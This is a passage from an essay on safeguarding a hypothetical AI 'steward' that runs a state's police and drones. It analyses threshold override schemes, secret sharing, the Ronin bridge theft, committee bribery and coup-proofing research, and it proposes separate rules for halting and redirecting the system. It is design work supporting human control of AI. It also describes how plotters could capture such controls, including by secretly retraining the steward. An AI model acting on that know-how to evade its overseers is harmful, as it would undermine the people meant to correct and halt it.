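According to Sokov, three men had to collude to take over the Soviet nuclear command system in 1991. Beanstalk had a seemingly much stricter rule, two-thirds of all votes, but the attacker could acquire those votes just for the attack. A designer can therefore tell little about a rule's strength from the number of consents it requires without knowing how plotters might obtain them.

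### Thresholds and secret sharing

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, any *k* of the *n* holders can use the override together, but no smaller group can. The republic could employ a clerk to enforce the rule by counting signatures, but plotters could capture the clerk. Cryptographers prefer to build the rule into the key itself. In the republic, this key would sign instructions to the steward, which would ignore any instruction without a valid signature.

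The cryptographer Adi Shamir begins *How to Share a Secret* (1979) with a puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. If they use padlocks, there must be a separate lock for each group of five that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the scientists need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

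Shamir replaces the locks with points on a curve. Suppose any two of three holders should be able to recover the number 7. The designer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The three holders get its heights at steps one, two and three, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. A holder who knows only the height at step one can draw a line through it from any starting number, so he learns nothing about the secret. To make this exact, Shamir uses remainders after division by a large prime, which leaves every possible secret equally likely. A rule that needs three holders uses a parabola, and a 5-of-9 rule uses a curve with five coefficients.

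With nine pieces and a threshold of five, the republic could lose any four pieces and still recover the key, while plotters who stole four would learn nothing about the key. The designer can also issue new pieces for the same key by drawing a new curve through the same starting point. Old pieces do not work with new ones, so plotters who captured one holder a year would have to start again after each reissue.

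Shamir also describes a version in which some people get more pieces than others. A company could require three pieces to sign a cheque and give its president three, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that the president could sign alone. This is convenient for a company, but a state that did the same with its override would let one person use it alone.

Secret sharing protects only the key, so the steward still has to obey the key and nothing else. The pieces also have to be combined somewhere. In Shamir's company example, a device reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device contains no secret between uses, so nobody gains by inspecting it then, but someone who altered it could copy the key the next time three honest executives signed.

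### Using the override and blocking it

If using the override takes the consent of *k* of its *n* holders, plotters need *k* holders to use it and *n* − *k* + 1 to block it, because that leaves the lawful side one short. Under 5 of 9, both numbers are five. Under 7 of 9, plotters need seven holders to use the override but only three to block it. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so with *n* fixed, each extra consent required to use the override lowers the number needed to block it by one.

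Plotters may want only to block the override. If they have already taken over the steward through its engineers, the remaining danger to them is that the lawful holders will halt it. Shamir saw the same problem in groups whose members distrust each other. Requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto, which can paralyse the group, so he recommended choosing *k* and *n* so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can stop it.

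To compare rules, suppose that plotters have a probability *p* of capturing any one holder, whether by bribery, threats or theft of his key, and that each capture is independent of the others. The chance that they capture at least *k* of *n* is

P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders from *n*. For 5 of 9 with *p* = 10%, there are 126 possible groups of five, and the chance of capturing exactly five holders comes to 0.083%. Adding the cases of six or more brings the total to 0.089%.

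| Rule | Chance that plotters can use the override | Chance that plotters can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 9 | 61% | almost zero |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.089% | 0.089% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |

The 10% is invented, and nobody has data to estimate it, but the table is useful for comparing rules. Letting any one of nine people command the steward is about six times as dangerous as having a single holder, because plotters can pick the weakest of the nine. Moving from 5 of 9 to 7 of 9 makes misuse about 300 times less likely but blocking about 60 times more likely. A state could avoid part of this trade-off by setting different thresholds for different powers.

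The benefit of a threshold also depends on how well each holder resists. If *p*, the chance that a given holder gives in, is 30%, plotters can use a 5-of-9 override about 9.9% of the time. That is only three times better than having a single holder. If *p* is 50%, their chance is 50% whether the rule is one holder, 3 of 5 or 5 of 9. Above 50%, adding holders to a majority rule helps the plotters.

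### When one event takes several holders

Those numbers depend mostly on the assumption that holders are compromised independently of one another, which is rarely true. One event or weakness, called a common cause, can compromise several holders at once. Plotters might arrest all nine at a state dinner, or find a flaw in the model of signing device that all nine carry.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of an event that gives plotters every holder. If *c* is that chance, the total becomes

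*c* + (1 − *c*) × P.

For 5 of 9 this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00089, or about 2.1%. That is more than twenty times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. The 2% is as invented as the 10%, but under this formula no choice of *k* and *n* can bring the total below *c*. Raising the threshold to 7 of 9 lowers the risk of misuse only from about 2.1% to 2.0%, while halving the common cause to 1% lowers it to 1.1% with the threshold unchanged. Once a rule requires several consents, a designer gains more by keeping the holders from gathering in one place than by adding holders.

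A common cause usually compromises only some of the holders. Suppose four of the republic's nine holders work for the interior ministry, and plotters again have a 10% chance of capturing the ministry, which would give them all four. They would then need only one of the other five, so their chance of getting the required five rises from 0.089% to about 4.1%. If a fifth holder has also given the ministry standing permission to sign for him, capturing the ministry is enough, and the chance is 10%, the same as with a single holder.

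### Nominal and effective holders

In 2022, the Ronin network, which moved money for the online game Axie Infinity, held players' digital currency in a "bridge". Nine computers called validators approved deposits and withdrawals, and five of them had to sign each one (Fortune, 2022). But according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis, the company that ran the network, controlled four validators, and Axie DAO, a separate organisation linked to the game, ran a fifth. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO for help, and Axie DAO let the company sign transactions on its behalf. The two ended the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

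The Ronin cryptocurrency bridge nominally required signatures from five of nine holders, but access to the systems of one company, Sky Mavis, could yield all five. On 23 March 2022 an attacker with five signatures took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group. Sky Mavis found out six days later, when a user could not make a withdrawal. Under a threshold rule like this one, five holders can act without the other four knowing, so an override should notify all nine whenever any five use it.

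Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine. It had chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network, and a higher number would have held up payments. The new rule was much harder to misuse, but any two validators could now block a payment, so a company that ran four could have frozen the bridge alone. Sky Mavis also blamed the theft on having too few validators. Ronin's later account, *Back to Building*, reports 11 and sets a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long run. Having too few validators is a doubtful explanation, because even 21 would be vulnerable if one company could sign for 11 of them. Nine validators run by nine unconnected operators would have withstood a breach of any one company.

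To find the effective threshold, a designer can list the parties that could control several holders at once, then find the smallest number of separate parties whose capture would yield *k* consents. In Ronin's case it was one. For a government override, these parties are usually a shared employer, a shared supplier and a shared appointing office. Holders with the same employer share a building, a network and a boss. A supplier that makes or services all the signing devices can reach every holder without meeting any of them. A president who can dismiss five of the nine holders from their ordinary jobs may not have to capture anyone. Repeating this with *n* − *k* + 1 in place of *k* gives the effective number needed to block.

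Relying on the same information can also make override holders less independent of one another, and this is harder to see on an organisation chart. Rost observes that a central bank may explain its reasoning badly and still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders, so a weakness in one check does not disable the others. He argues that with a superintelligent governing system, explanation, questioning and sanctions would all weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the system is doing.

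His argument concerns different kinds of check, but it also applies to nine people performing the same one. All nine would consult the same engineers about a retrained steward, so those engineers are one common cause. The steward's own advice is another if the nine rely on it for briefings. Rost suggests having several AI systems check one another to avoid a single point of failure. A cheaper precaution for the republic would be to give groups of holders their own technical advisers from different institutions, although advisers who trained at the same university and use the same test software would still share some blind spots.

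### Buying a committee cheaply

Plotters can use bribery to win over holders even if they have no employer or supplier in common. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) shows that corrupting a committee may cost almost nothing, rather than more than corrupting one person, if the briber can pay a different amount for votes that turn out to be decisive.

His working version, Dal Bó (2004), explains this with three neighbours who jointly own a green area. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses, which would leave each neighbour, say, 10,000 dollars worse off. The sale needs two votes out of three. The developer promises every neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus 10,000 dollars if that vote is decisive.

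Each neighbour reasons that if the other two vote the same way, his vote can't change the result, so he may as well vote yes and take the penny. If they split, his yes decides the sale, but the developer compensates him for his loss. Voting yes is better in every case, so all three do it. Because the vote is three to nothing, no single vote was decisive, and the developer keeps her promise by paying only three pennies.

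The neighbours can't protect themselves by agreeing beforehand to vote no, because the promise is unenforceable and each of them would still gain by breaking it. The scheme works on a committee of any size, under any voting rule except unanimity. Under the republic's 5-of-9 rule, a briber would need only six holders to accept, one more than the threshold, so that no single holder's consent was decisive. Requiring unanimity defeats the scheme because every vote is decisive, but it also lets plotters block the override by capturing one holder.

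Dal Bó's own remedy is secret voting, which makes bribery more expensive. A briber who cannot see individual votes can only make payment depend on the committee's decision. To be confident of winning, she has to compensate a majority in full, which costs about $20,000 in the example. With nine holders, she would need to compensate five.

Secrecy does not always help, because open votes let constituents punish the members who sold them out. Dal Bó assumes that constituents throw out every member after a bad decision by secret vote, but only those who voted for it if the vote was public. Suppose each of three members would lose 10 from the bad decision itself and 1 from losing his seat. Buying them costs 3 if they vote openly and 22 if they vote secretly. If the seat is worth 30 instead of 1, the cost is 80 either way, and public voting is better because honest members keep their seats. Dal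 Bó therefore advises keeping votes secret unless constituents are well informed and members have a lot to lose by displeasing them.

A successful coup might remove the people who would punish an override holder for selling his consent, so he would expect punishment only if the coup failed. This makes accountability a weaker protection than it is in a legislature and strengthens the case for secrecy. But Dal Bó adds that publicity is better if the briber has a spy who can see the votes, because secrecy then hides them only from the constituents. A steward that ran the cameras in the voting room could be that spy. Secret consent also makes it harder to find out afterwards who approved an unlawful instruction.

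The model makes strong assumptions. In its basic version, members care only about money and the outcome, though Dal Bó later adds the cost of being seen to vote badly. Nobody reports the offer to the police, and members must believe that the briber will pay. Dal Bó thinks this belief is reasonable when the briber is, say, a large corporation that deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for paying. Officers who plan to seize power once have no such reputation, and a holder could hardly enforce their promise in court. A sitting president who has rewarded his friends for ten years is more believable, so the model is a better guide to self-coups than to coups by people outside the presidency.

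How much incorruptible members help depends on the threshold. If two of the nine holders would never sell their consent, a briber facing a 5-of-9 rule can ignore them. Under 7 of 9 she needs all of the other seven, so each of their votes is decisive and she must pay all seven in full. In another of Dal Bó's remedies, members can vote secretly to require unanimity before they vote on the proposal. This prevents the nearly free capture, because a member would rather make his own vote decisive than be outvoted and receive only a penny. But if the switch to unanimity needs everyone's agreement, the briber can prevent it by fully compensating a single member. If any one member can force the switch, the briber has to compensate them all, but then every member effectively has a veto over everything.

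### A threshold system that works: the internet's root key

The republic's designers could study a threshold system that has run since 2010. It helps secure the Domain Name System, which computers use to find the numerical address that matches a web address. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answer. Without them, an attacker could send people to fraudulent sites. An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, operates the master key for these signatures through a function known as IANA. ICANN's *Inside the Room* explains that the master key signs another key, which signs the data at the root of the system.

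IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the key. They must come from separate organisations that are independent of ICANN, its affiliate and Verisign, the company that maintains the root data. If the devices that hold the key fail, five of seven holders of recovery shares can help to restore it from backups. At the invented 10% chance of capturing each holder, plotters would capture at least three of seven about 2.6% of the time and at least five of seven about 0.018% of the time. The lower threshold suits a routine task that must happen every few months, before the signatures expire.

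The officers meet at one of two secure sites, in Virginia and California, normally four times a year. Two authorised people have to open the secure room together, according to a presentation published by RIPE (2020), a body of European network operators. Another designated person opens the safe that contains the signing device, which is never connected to a network and can destroy its signing key if it detects tampering. Each officer brings a mechanical key to a deposit box in a second safe, where his smart card is kept. Three officers insert their cards one after another and must stay while the device is active. The device signs the keys that will protect the root for the next three months, and the operators then shut it down.

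The ceremonies take place in public view. For the one held on 30 April 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script and the device's logs. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an officer calls the community members witnesses, whose presence helps the public trust the system. "Witnesses" may describe their role better than "holders". The policy sets the same PIN for every smart card and prints it, so the cards are only as safe as the boxes that hold them, which are in the operator's building.

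The pandemic put the threshold of three at risk. At the end of March 2020, Davies (2020) explained for IANA in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that he was not confident of getting the normal quorum, because some people had withdrawn and others could not fly. A single event had made holders unavailable even though the designers had deliberately scattered them around the world. In a slide deck, IANA (2020) calls that dispersal, which exists to prevent collusion, "your worst enemy" in recovering from such a threat. According to the deck, staff had already drilled open the boxes of two representatives who resigned.

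Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four representatives sent in their deposit-box keys for the ceremony on 23 April 2020 and staff acted as their surrogates. The staff signed three quarters' worth of keys at once, and IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the next ceremony did not take place until February 2021. Even if no representative can help, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff film the event, sign attestations and drill open the deposit boxes.

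In an emergency, the operator's staff can do without the three officers, though they can't easily hide it. That visibility protects the root key because users would have time to stop trusting it, and ICANN would have to explain itself. An override that insiders could drill open on film would be less safe, since plotters who had redirected the steward overnight might not care about being discovered in the morning. The long run of uneventful ceremonies also can't show how the system would stand up to determined plotters, since no one is known to have tried to capture the officers. It is better evidence that a threshold group can be kept in working order for sixteen years. IANA has replaced officers regularly, and the recovery shareholders must prove once a year that they still have their shares. The republic could easily copy both practices.

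### The case for few and the case for many

A small group can act quickly. If the steward's drones have mistaken a fishing fleet for an invasion, the holders may have only minutes to stop them. Suppose each holder has an 80% chance of answering in time. At least three of five will then answer 94% of the time, at least five of nine 98% of the time, and at least seven of nine only 74% of the time. A larger group can therefore be more reliable than one person if the threshold is about half, but these figures leave out the extra time nine people need to understand the problem and agree.

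Responsibility is also clearer in a small group. If one named person redirects the steward to bad ends or fails to halt it in time, the public knows whom to blame. When any five of nine holders can act together, each of the five can say that one of the other four could have signed in his place. Dal Bó's neighbours could say something similar, since none of them individually decided the outcome.

Fewer holders are also cheaper to protect. Spreading the budget for bodyguards, secure houses and background checks over nine people may leave each of them more exposed. If the republic could cut each holder's chance of capture to 4% by guarding five holders well, plotters would capture at least three of the five about 0.06% of the time. This is slightly safer than requiring five of nine holders when each has a 10% chance of capture.

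A single holder nevertheless recreates the conditions of a palace revolution, and the arithmetic favours spreading the power as long as the holders are independent. The capture formula also leaves out an advantage of a larger threshold, which is that plotters who use persuasion or bribery have to approach more people who might report them. If each person they approach has a 20% chance of going to the police, the risk of being reported is 20% with one holder, 49% with three and 67% with five. Luttwak's plotters kept their numbers small for the same reason. This protection is weaker against theft, because plotters can trick someone without telling him about the plot. The Ronin thief got in by deceiving one Sky Mavis employee and never had to ask a validator's operator for consent.

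Adding holders beyond about nine brings little benefit. If there is a 2% chance that a common cause compromises every holder, adding more could improve on 5 of 9 by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and 21 holders would mean twelve more people to vet, guard and train. Finding independent people matters more. With the same invented 10% chance of capturing any one holder, plotters capture three of five unconnected holders 0.86% of the time, against 4.1% for five of nine when four of the nine work for one ministry. A republic that can find only five people without a common employer, supplier or patron should stop at five.

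## What research on dividing armed force says about dividing the override

The closest evidence on how a divided override might work comes from armies, which rulers have often divided to protect themselves. Political scientists call the steps a regime takes to prevent a military coup "coup-proofing". Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, found the same five steps in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own tribe or sect. They built a second armed force beside the army and set up several security agencies to watch the officers and each other. They funded all this, and they trained their regular officers well. Quinlivan argues that training helps prevent coups because skilled officers see more clearly how many units a coup would need. Each extra unit means more messages between conspirators, and so more chances for an agency to intercept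 one.

Building rival forces, or counterbalancing, is the step most like dividing an override. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) is the fullest study of the practice. She explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that these forces report to the regime independently of the military chain of command and have access to the places that coup plotters try to seize.

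### How rival forces check each other

According to Quinlivan, a rival force has to be loyal, close to the capital and strong enough to fight disloyal troops around the few places that matter. It doesn't have to be able to win a civil war.

Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. After Hafez al-Asad seized power in November 1970, he created the Defense Companies to guard airfields and key buildings around Damascus, and put his brother Rifaat in command. When Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him. Rifaat's four brigades were the largest force in the capital. Asad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard, a rival force. The two sides faced each other for more than a month in early 1984, until Rifaat met his brother and accepted his authority. Asad later sent him abroad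 and reduced the core of the Defense Companies to an ordinary army division on ordinary pay.

The threat in 1984 came from the force that Asad had created to protect himself, and he survived because he had other forces. Iraq had only one security chief in June 1973, Nazim Kzar, and his badly organised coup attempt almost succeeded. The regime then multiplied its security agencies. An essay in the Journal of Democracy links the 2025 attempt in Benin to an "elite-forces trap", in which states build up elite units to fight terrorism but neglect how those units are governed. A special office that guarded the republic's override would also need a check of its own, because it could try to seize the override itself.

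### Fewer successful coups, but not fewer attempts

Counterbalancing could deter coup attempts or make them more likely to fail. Studies that separate these two effects have found different effects on attempts, and the results depend partly on how each study defines a rival force.

Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) tested two measures, the effective number of ground forces and the presence of paramilitary forces. The effective number gives little weight to small organisations. It is usually calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, so an army with 90% of the troops and a guard with 10% count as about 1.2 forces. According to the summary in Jin's *Coup-proofing* (2024), the effective number had no significant relationship with coup attempts or their outcomes, but countries with paramilitary forces had significantly fewer attempts,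 and the attempts that did occur there succeeded less often.

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, tested for a curved rather than linear relationship between military division and coup risk. They found that division lowers the risk up to about two equally strong military organisations, and that further division raises it again.

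De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but not less frequent. Her new dataset covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She built it from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to find out who supervised each force and where it was based.

| Study | Measure of division | Coup attempts | Success of attempts |
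|---|---|---|---|
| Powell, 2012 | Effective number of ground forces | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Powell, 2012 | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Lower |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Balance among rival organisations | Fewest near two equal forces | Lowest near two equal forces |
| De Bruin | Forces outside the military chain of command | No fewer, and more in the year after a ruler adds a force | Lower |

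Other work supports De Bruin's doubts that counterbalancing deters coup attempts. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes of coups on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011, using more than three million versions of their model. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. Jerg Gutmann, one of the team, wrote in a review of De Bruin's book that this work had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He also asked how her result on coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing, a fair question since Powell's two measures differ so much. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing ended the rapid runs of coups and kept rulers in office longer, but that the general risk of a coup stayed high.

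The effect may also depend on who is plotting. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), using data from the same region, found that counterbalancing works better against coups by elite officers than by lower-ranking combat officers. Generals have to coordinate with other commanders, and rival forces are meant to make that hard. The holders of an override are more like generals than captains, so the evidence on elite officers is more relevant.

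### Why divided forces defeat coups

The lower success rate could have two explanations. Commanders of rival forces rarely meet, so plotters find it hard to coordinate with them. Rival forces also have reasons to resist, because a new regime might demote or disband them. De Bruin compared the two explanations in sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that resistance mattered much more.

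The game with 100 army units helps to show why. A coup there needs 40 units, and a commander joins if he thinks each colleague's chance of joining is above about 43%. Suppose 20 of the units are guards, who never join because the plotters would disband them. If the guards stay in barracks, the coup is somewhat harder, because the plotters need 40 of the other 80 units and a commander in one of those 80 joins only if he puts each colleague's chance above about 53%. If the guards fight and each guard unit cancels out one rebel unit, the coup is much harder, because the plotters need 60 of the 80 and the figure rises to about 78%.

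De Bruin's finding about attempts is puzzling. Capozza argues that about half of all coups succeed because plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk. If so, a stronger defence should lead to fewer attempts with about the same success rate. De Bruin found instead that counterbalancing lowers the success rate without reducing the number of attempts. Plotters may underestimate how hard the guards will fight, or counterbalancing may anger some officers enough to act on poor odds.

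### The year after a ruler creates a new force

De Bruin found that a coup attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new rival force, which suggests that the new force causes anger. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the increase comes from new popular militias and intelligence services, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect.

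Her case studies fit this pattern only partly. The leaders of Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power. Mali's leader created a popular militia and Ghana's a presidential guard, and neither stayed in power. Ghana fits poorly because new presidential guards did not raise the risk in her statistics. Four cases are too few to show which type of force is safest.

An example with invented numbers shows how the effects on attempts and success combine. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of a successful coup is 2%. If a rival force lowers the success rate to 30%, the yearly risk falls to 1.2%. But if creating the force doubles the chance of an attempt in the next year, the risk that year is 2.4%, higher than it would be without the force. Over ten years the force still reduces the expected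 number of successful coups from 0.20 to 0.13, but it increases the risk for a ruler who expects to be in office for only a year.

### Leaders who fear coups divide their armies

Rulers choose when to create rival forces, which makes it hard to measure whether those forces prevent coups. If rulers create them when they fear a coup, their countries would have had more attempts anyway, and counterbalancing would look useless or harmful even if it helped. If they do so only when they feel safe enough to offend the officers, counterbalancing would look more effective than it is. Jin lists published studies finding that rulers coup-proof when the risk rises and others finding that they do so when it falls. A newer paper, *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), examines how dictators manage to divide their forces despite the risk of retaliation, focusing on timing and the effects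 of a failed coup. If rulers tend to act just after surviving an attempt, the new force and the next attempt may both result from the earlier one.

De Bruin admits that she could not find evidence to favour her own explanation of the rise in coup attempts over the possibility that rulers at greater risk both create more forces and face more coups. Her result on coup success is somewhat safer, because a military's strength correlated only weakly with both counterbalancing and coup success, and so probably does not explain it. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), she adds that many earlier studies looked only at rulers who had divided their forces and survived, which can't show whether the division saved them. Her study also includes cases where dividing the forces failed. Still, rulers who manage to build a loyal rival force may also be better at other things that defeat coups.

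### What rulers pay for division

Rival forces weaken the regular army. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that counterbalancing takes resources from the army and makes its parts harder to coordinate. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing makes armies perform worse in battle. In Quinlivan's account of Syria, for example, new tanks went first to the units around Damascus, and the older tanks they replaced went to the troops facing the enemy.

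Rulers also hesitate to send their guards away from the capital. Iraq kept its Republican Guard out of the invasion of Iran in September 1980, and brought it in only after the regular forces had stalled at Khorramshahr. Even then, it sent one unit back to protect the regime. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, argues that this reluctance can help civil conflict start, and expects the risk to grow with the leader's fear of a coup.

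Rival forces can also turn a failed coup into a war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that the risk is higher if the government has an armed counterweight. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and another in 1965 that became a civil war. Resistance that makes a coup fail may also prolong the fighting.

### What carries over to the holders of an override

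De Bruin's main result gives limited support for dividing an override, because the holders have no troops. Under the republic's 5-of-9 rule, once plotters have five consents, the other four holders can object but cannot stop the drones. Those four are like the guards who stay in barracks. To resist like the guards who fight, they would need to control something the steward does not run, such as a court whose rulings the infantry would follow.

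Guards resist because they expect to lose their jobs if the coup succeeds, and this motive is easier to copy. A designer could choose holders from institutions that a coup would weaken or abolish, such as the constitutional court, the opposition and elected regional governments. These holders would also have no common employer. A holder from the president's own office might gain from a self-coup.

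Nine people who rehearse with the override four times a year can plot because they meet without arousing suspicion, as officers in a unified army do. Rival commanders mostly lack this opportunity. De Bruin's evidence that coordination matters less than resistance makes the risk of a plot less worrying. If the holders never met, they would lose the practice of working together, which would probably be worse than that risk.

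The rise in coup attempts after a ruler creates a new force, if it is real, suggests that the timing of dividing the override matters. Suppose the republic let the president command the steward alone for five years, then passed a law giving the override to nine holders from the following January. The president's staff would have several months of knowing they were about to lose a power they still had. It would be safer to appoint the nine before the steward takes over any police or drones, when nobody yet has that power to lose. For the same reason, later reforms that take power away from existing holders should take effect quickly.

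Böhmelt and Pilster's turning point does not imply that an override should have two holders, because it describes organisations that can fight each other, and two holders of one override would have no means of fighting anyone.

### Where the comparison fails

A ruler who adds a second army gains a rival to the first, with its own soldiers, weapons, officers and supplies. Dividing an override among nine holders does not create a rival to the steward, because all nine share the same one. If engineers have secretly retrained it, it may ignore valid instructions from all nine.

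To copy counterbalancing more closely, the republic could divide the steward. One AI system could direct the police and another fly the drones, each with its own holders, engineers and supplier. Plotters who captured the police system would then face armed drones they did not control, as Rifaat faced the Special Forces. The two systems would also need separate fuel supplies, just as the infantry needs its own supply. Quinlivan notes that the Saudi air force commonly restricts fuel for training flights, which limits how far its aircraft can fly.

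This arrangement would probably have the drawbacks of divided armies. Two systems that share little information would defend the republic less well against a foreign attack. If plotters captured one, the other might fight it for control of the capital, perhaps before any human had decided it should. And if both suppliers had built on the same underlying model, plotters could use one flaw to capture both systems.

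Machines also lack some of the motives that make human guards useful, such as the fear that a new regime will cut their pay. A drone squadron resists a coup only if its designers have trained it to refuse or if the lawful holders still command it.

Rulers who built human guards also had a limited supply of loyal recruits. Asad's Alawite community was about 12% of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them per 1,000 Syrians, compared with the 20 or so that a government may need to keep order by force. Iraq's Republican Guard expanded from one brigade to 28 during the war with Iran, and the regime could no longer fill it from its inner circle. Large human forces therefore bring in people with other loyalties, who may refuse an order, whereas drones under a captured override would need no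 recruits.

The evidence also comes from a particular group of countries. Jin's own measure of coup-proofing covers 76 countries from 1965 to 2005 and leaves out long-standing democracies because they had little reason to coup-proof. De Bruin says her book covers traditional military coups, not self-coups, in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. She writes that Donald Trump's efforts to stay in power made her see the limits of that scope.

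The research's exclusion of self-coups matters most for an override. Rival forces protect whoever they report to, which is usually the ruler. A presidential guard that would stop a general from seizing parliament might help the president close it. If the president of the republic appointed all nine holders and could dismiss them, dividing the override would protect him from his generals but would not protect parliament from him.

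## Separating the power to stop from the power to redirect

A single 5-of-9 rule for the whole override would make switching the steward off as hard as giving it new masters. Plotters would gain very different things from the two powers, so a designer can set a separate rule for each.

### What each power is worth to plotters

Plotters who could redirect the steward could govern through it, but the power to stop it would only let them deprive the government of it. How much that would help them depends mainly on whether their own forces need the steward.

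In the game with 100 army units, plotters who took over the steward's 15 drone units still needed 25 of the 85 human-run units. If they can only halt the steward, the drones land and 85 units can still act. The coup needs 40% of those, or 34, which is not much fewer than the original 40. But if 45 of the human-run units rely on the steward for fuel and keep no reserves, a halt leaves only 40 units able to act, and the plotters need 16. The power to redirect would still help them more, because they could ground the same 45 units, keep the drones, and need only seven other units. But a halt would greatly help a general whose own regiments had fuel.

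A president planning a self-coup might want a halt for other reasons. If the steward refused his unlawful orders, he could switch it off and put loyal officials in its place. Or he could halt it, claim that it had malfunctioned, and rule by emergency decree while the ports were shut.

Still, a halt is less dangerous than a false instruction, because everyone notices when ships stop unloading, and somebody else can turn the steward back on. A false instruction to the police might go unnoticed for days, and by then the people who could have cancelled it might be in custody.

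### A split design for the republic

Suppose the republic keeps nine holders from unconnected institutions and adopts these rules:

| Power | Consents | When it takes effect | What plotters gain by capturing that many holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the steward or one of its functions | 2 of 9 | At once | A stoppage, until other holders lift it |
| Restart the last approved version | 5 of 9 | At once | The ability to lift a halt, or to keep one in place |
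| Give new goals or standing orders | 6 of 9 | After 72 hours | Command of the steward, if nobody objects in time |
| Retrain or replace it, or change the holders | 7 of 9 | After 30 days | Lasting control of the steward and the override, if nobody objects in time |

Any two holders can also object to a change during its waiting period. An objection freezes the change until the constitutional court rules on it, and meanwhile the steward keeps working under its old instructions.

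The threshold for a halt is low because the holders may need to stop a steward that is already doing harm, perhaps because plotters have corrupted it without touching the holders. Those plotters would have to capture eight of the nine holders to prevent a halt. However, plotters who want a halt need to capture only two. At the invented 10% chance of capturing each holder, they would get two or more about 23% of the time, which is higher than the 10% chance with a single holder.

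The republic can accept that risk because five holders can lift a halt. If plotters have captured two, the other seven can restart the steward the same evening. The captured pair could halt it again an hour later, so a holder whose halt the others have lifted should lose the power to call another for, say, a month. Plotters who had captured four holders could then stop the steward twice, briefly each time, but would need a fifth to keep it off.

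Requiring people to decide on the restart is safer than letting every halt expire after three days. Automatic expiry would prevent anyone from paralysing the state for long, but the steward would restart with the fault, or the plotters' instructions, still in it.

If plotters capture six holders, they can approve a new instruction, but any two of the three remaining lawful holders can object. The plotters therefore need eight holders, or six and the constitutional court. Giving the court this role makes it a target too, and a president who has appointed most of its judges may not need to capture it. To avoid a repeat of Beanstalk, where nobody understood the pending change in time, the republic's notices should state in plain words what the steward would do differently.

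Retraining the steward, replacing it and changing the holders share the highest threshold because any of them can change who is in control.

The design has two serious weaknesses, the first of which is speed. If an enemy attacks on Monday and the steward's standing orders are wrong, the holders can ground the drones at once but cannot correct the orders until Thursday. An emergency exception would be risky because plotters would claim an emergency, and Beanstalk's attacker used the fund's emergency procedure. The republic could instead approve a few wartime settings in advance, at the higher threshold and with the full delay, and let six holders switch one on immediately. Plotters who captured six holders could then choose only among settings that the state had already examined.

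The other weakness is that routine orders can be hard to tell apart from redirection. Ministers would give the steward hundreds of instructions a day, and no state could put each one through six holders and a three-day wait. But an order to move patrols from the harbour to the parliament square looks routine, and someone allowed to give only routine orders could combine them into a coup. The law could define redirection by its effect, so any order sending police or armed units towards parliament, the courts or the broadcasters, or restricting an official's movements, would need six consents. Ordinary software could check some of these orders against a map, but the steward would have to judge the harder cases.

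### What the state runs on during a halt

A halt is a usable remedy only if the country can get through it. The republic's tax office could wait for weeks and its hospitals for a few days, but its air defences could hardly wait at all. The holders must therefore be able to halt one function and leave the rest running.

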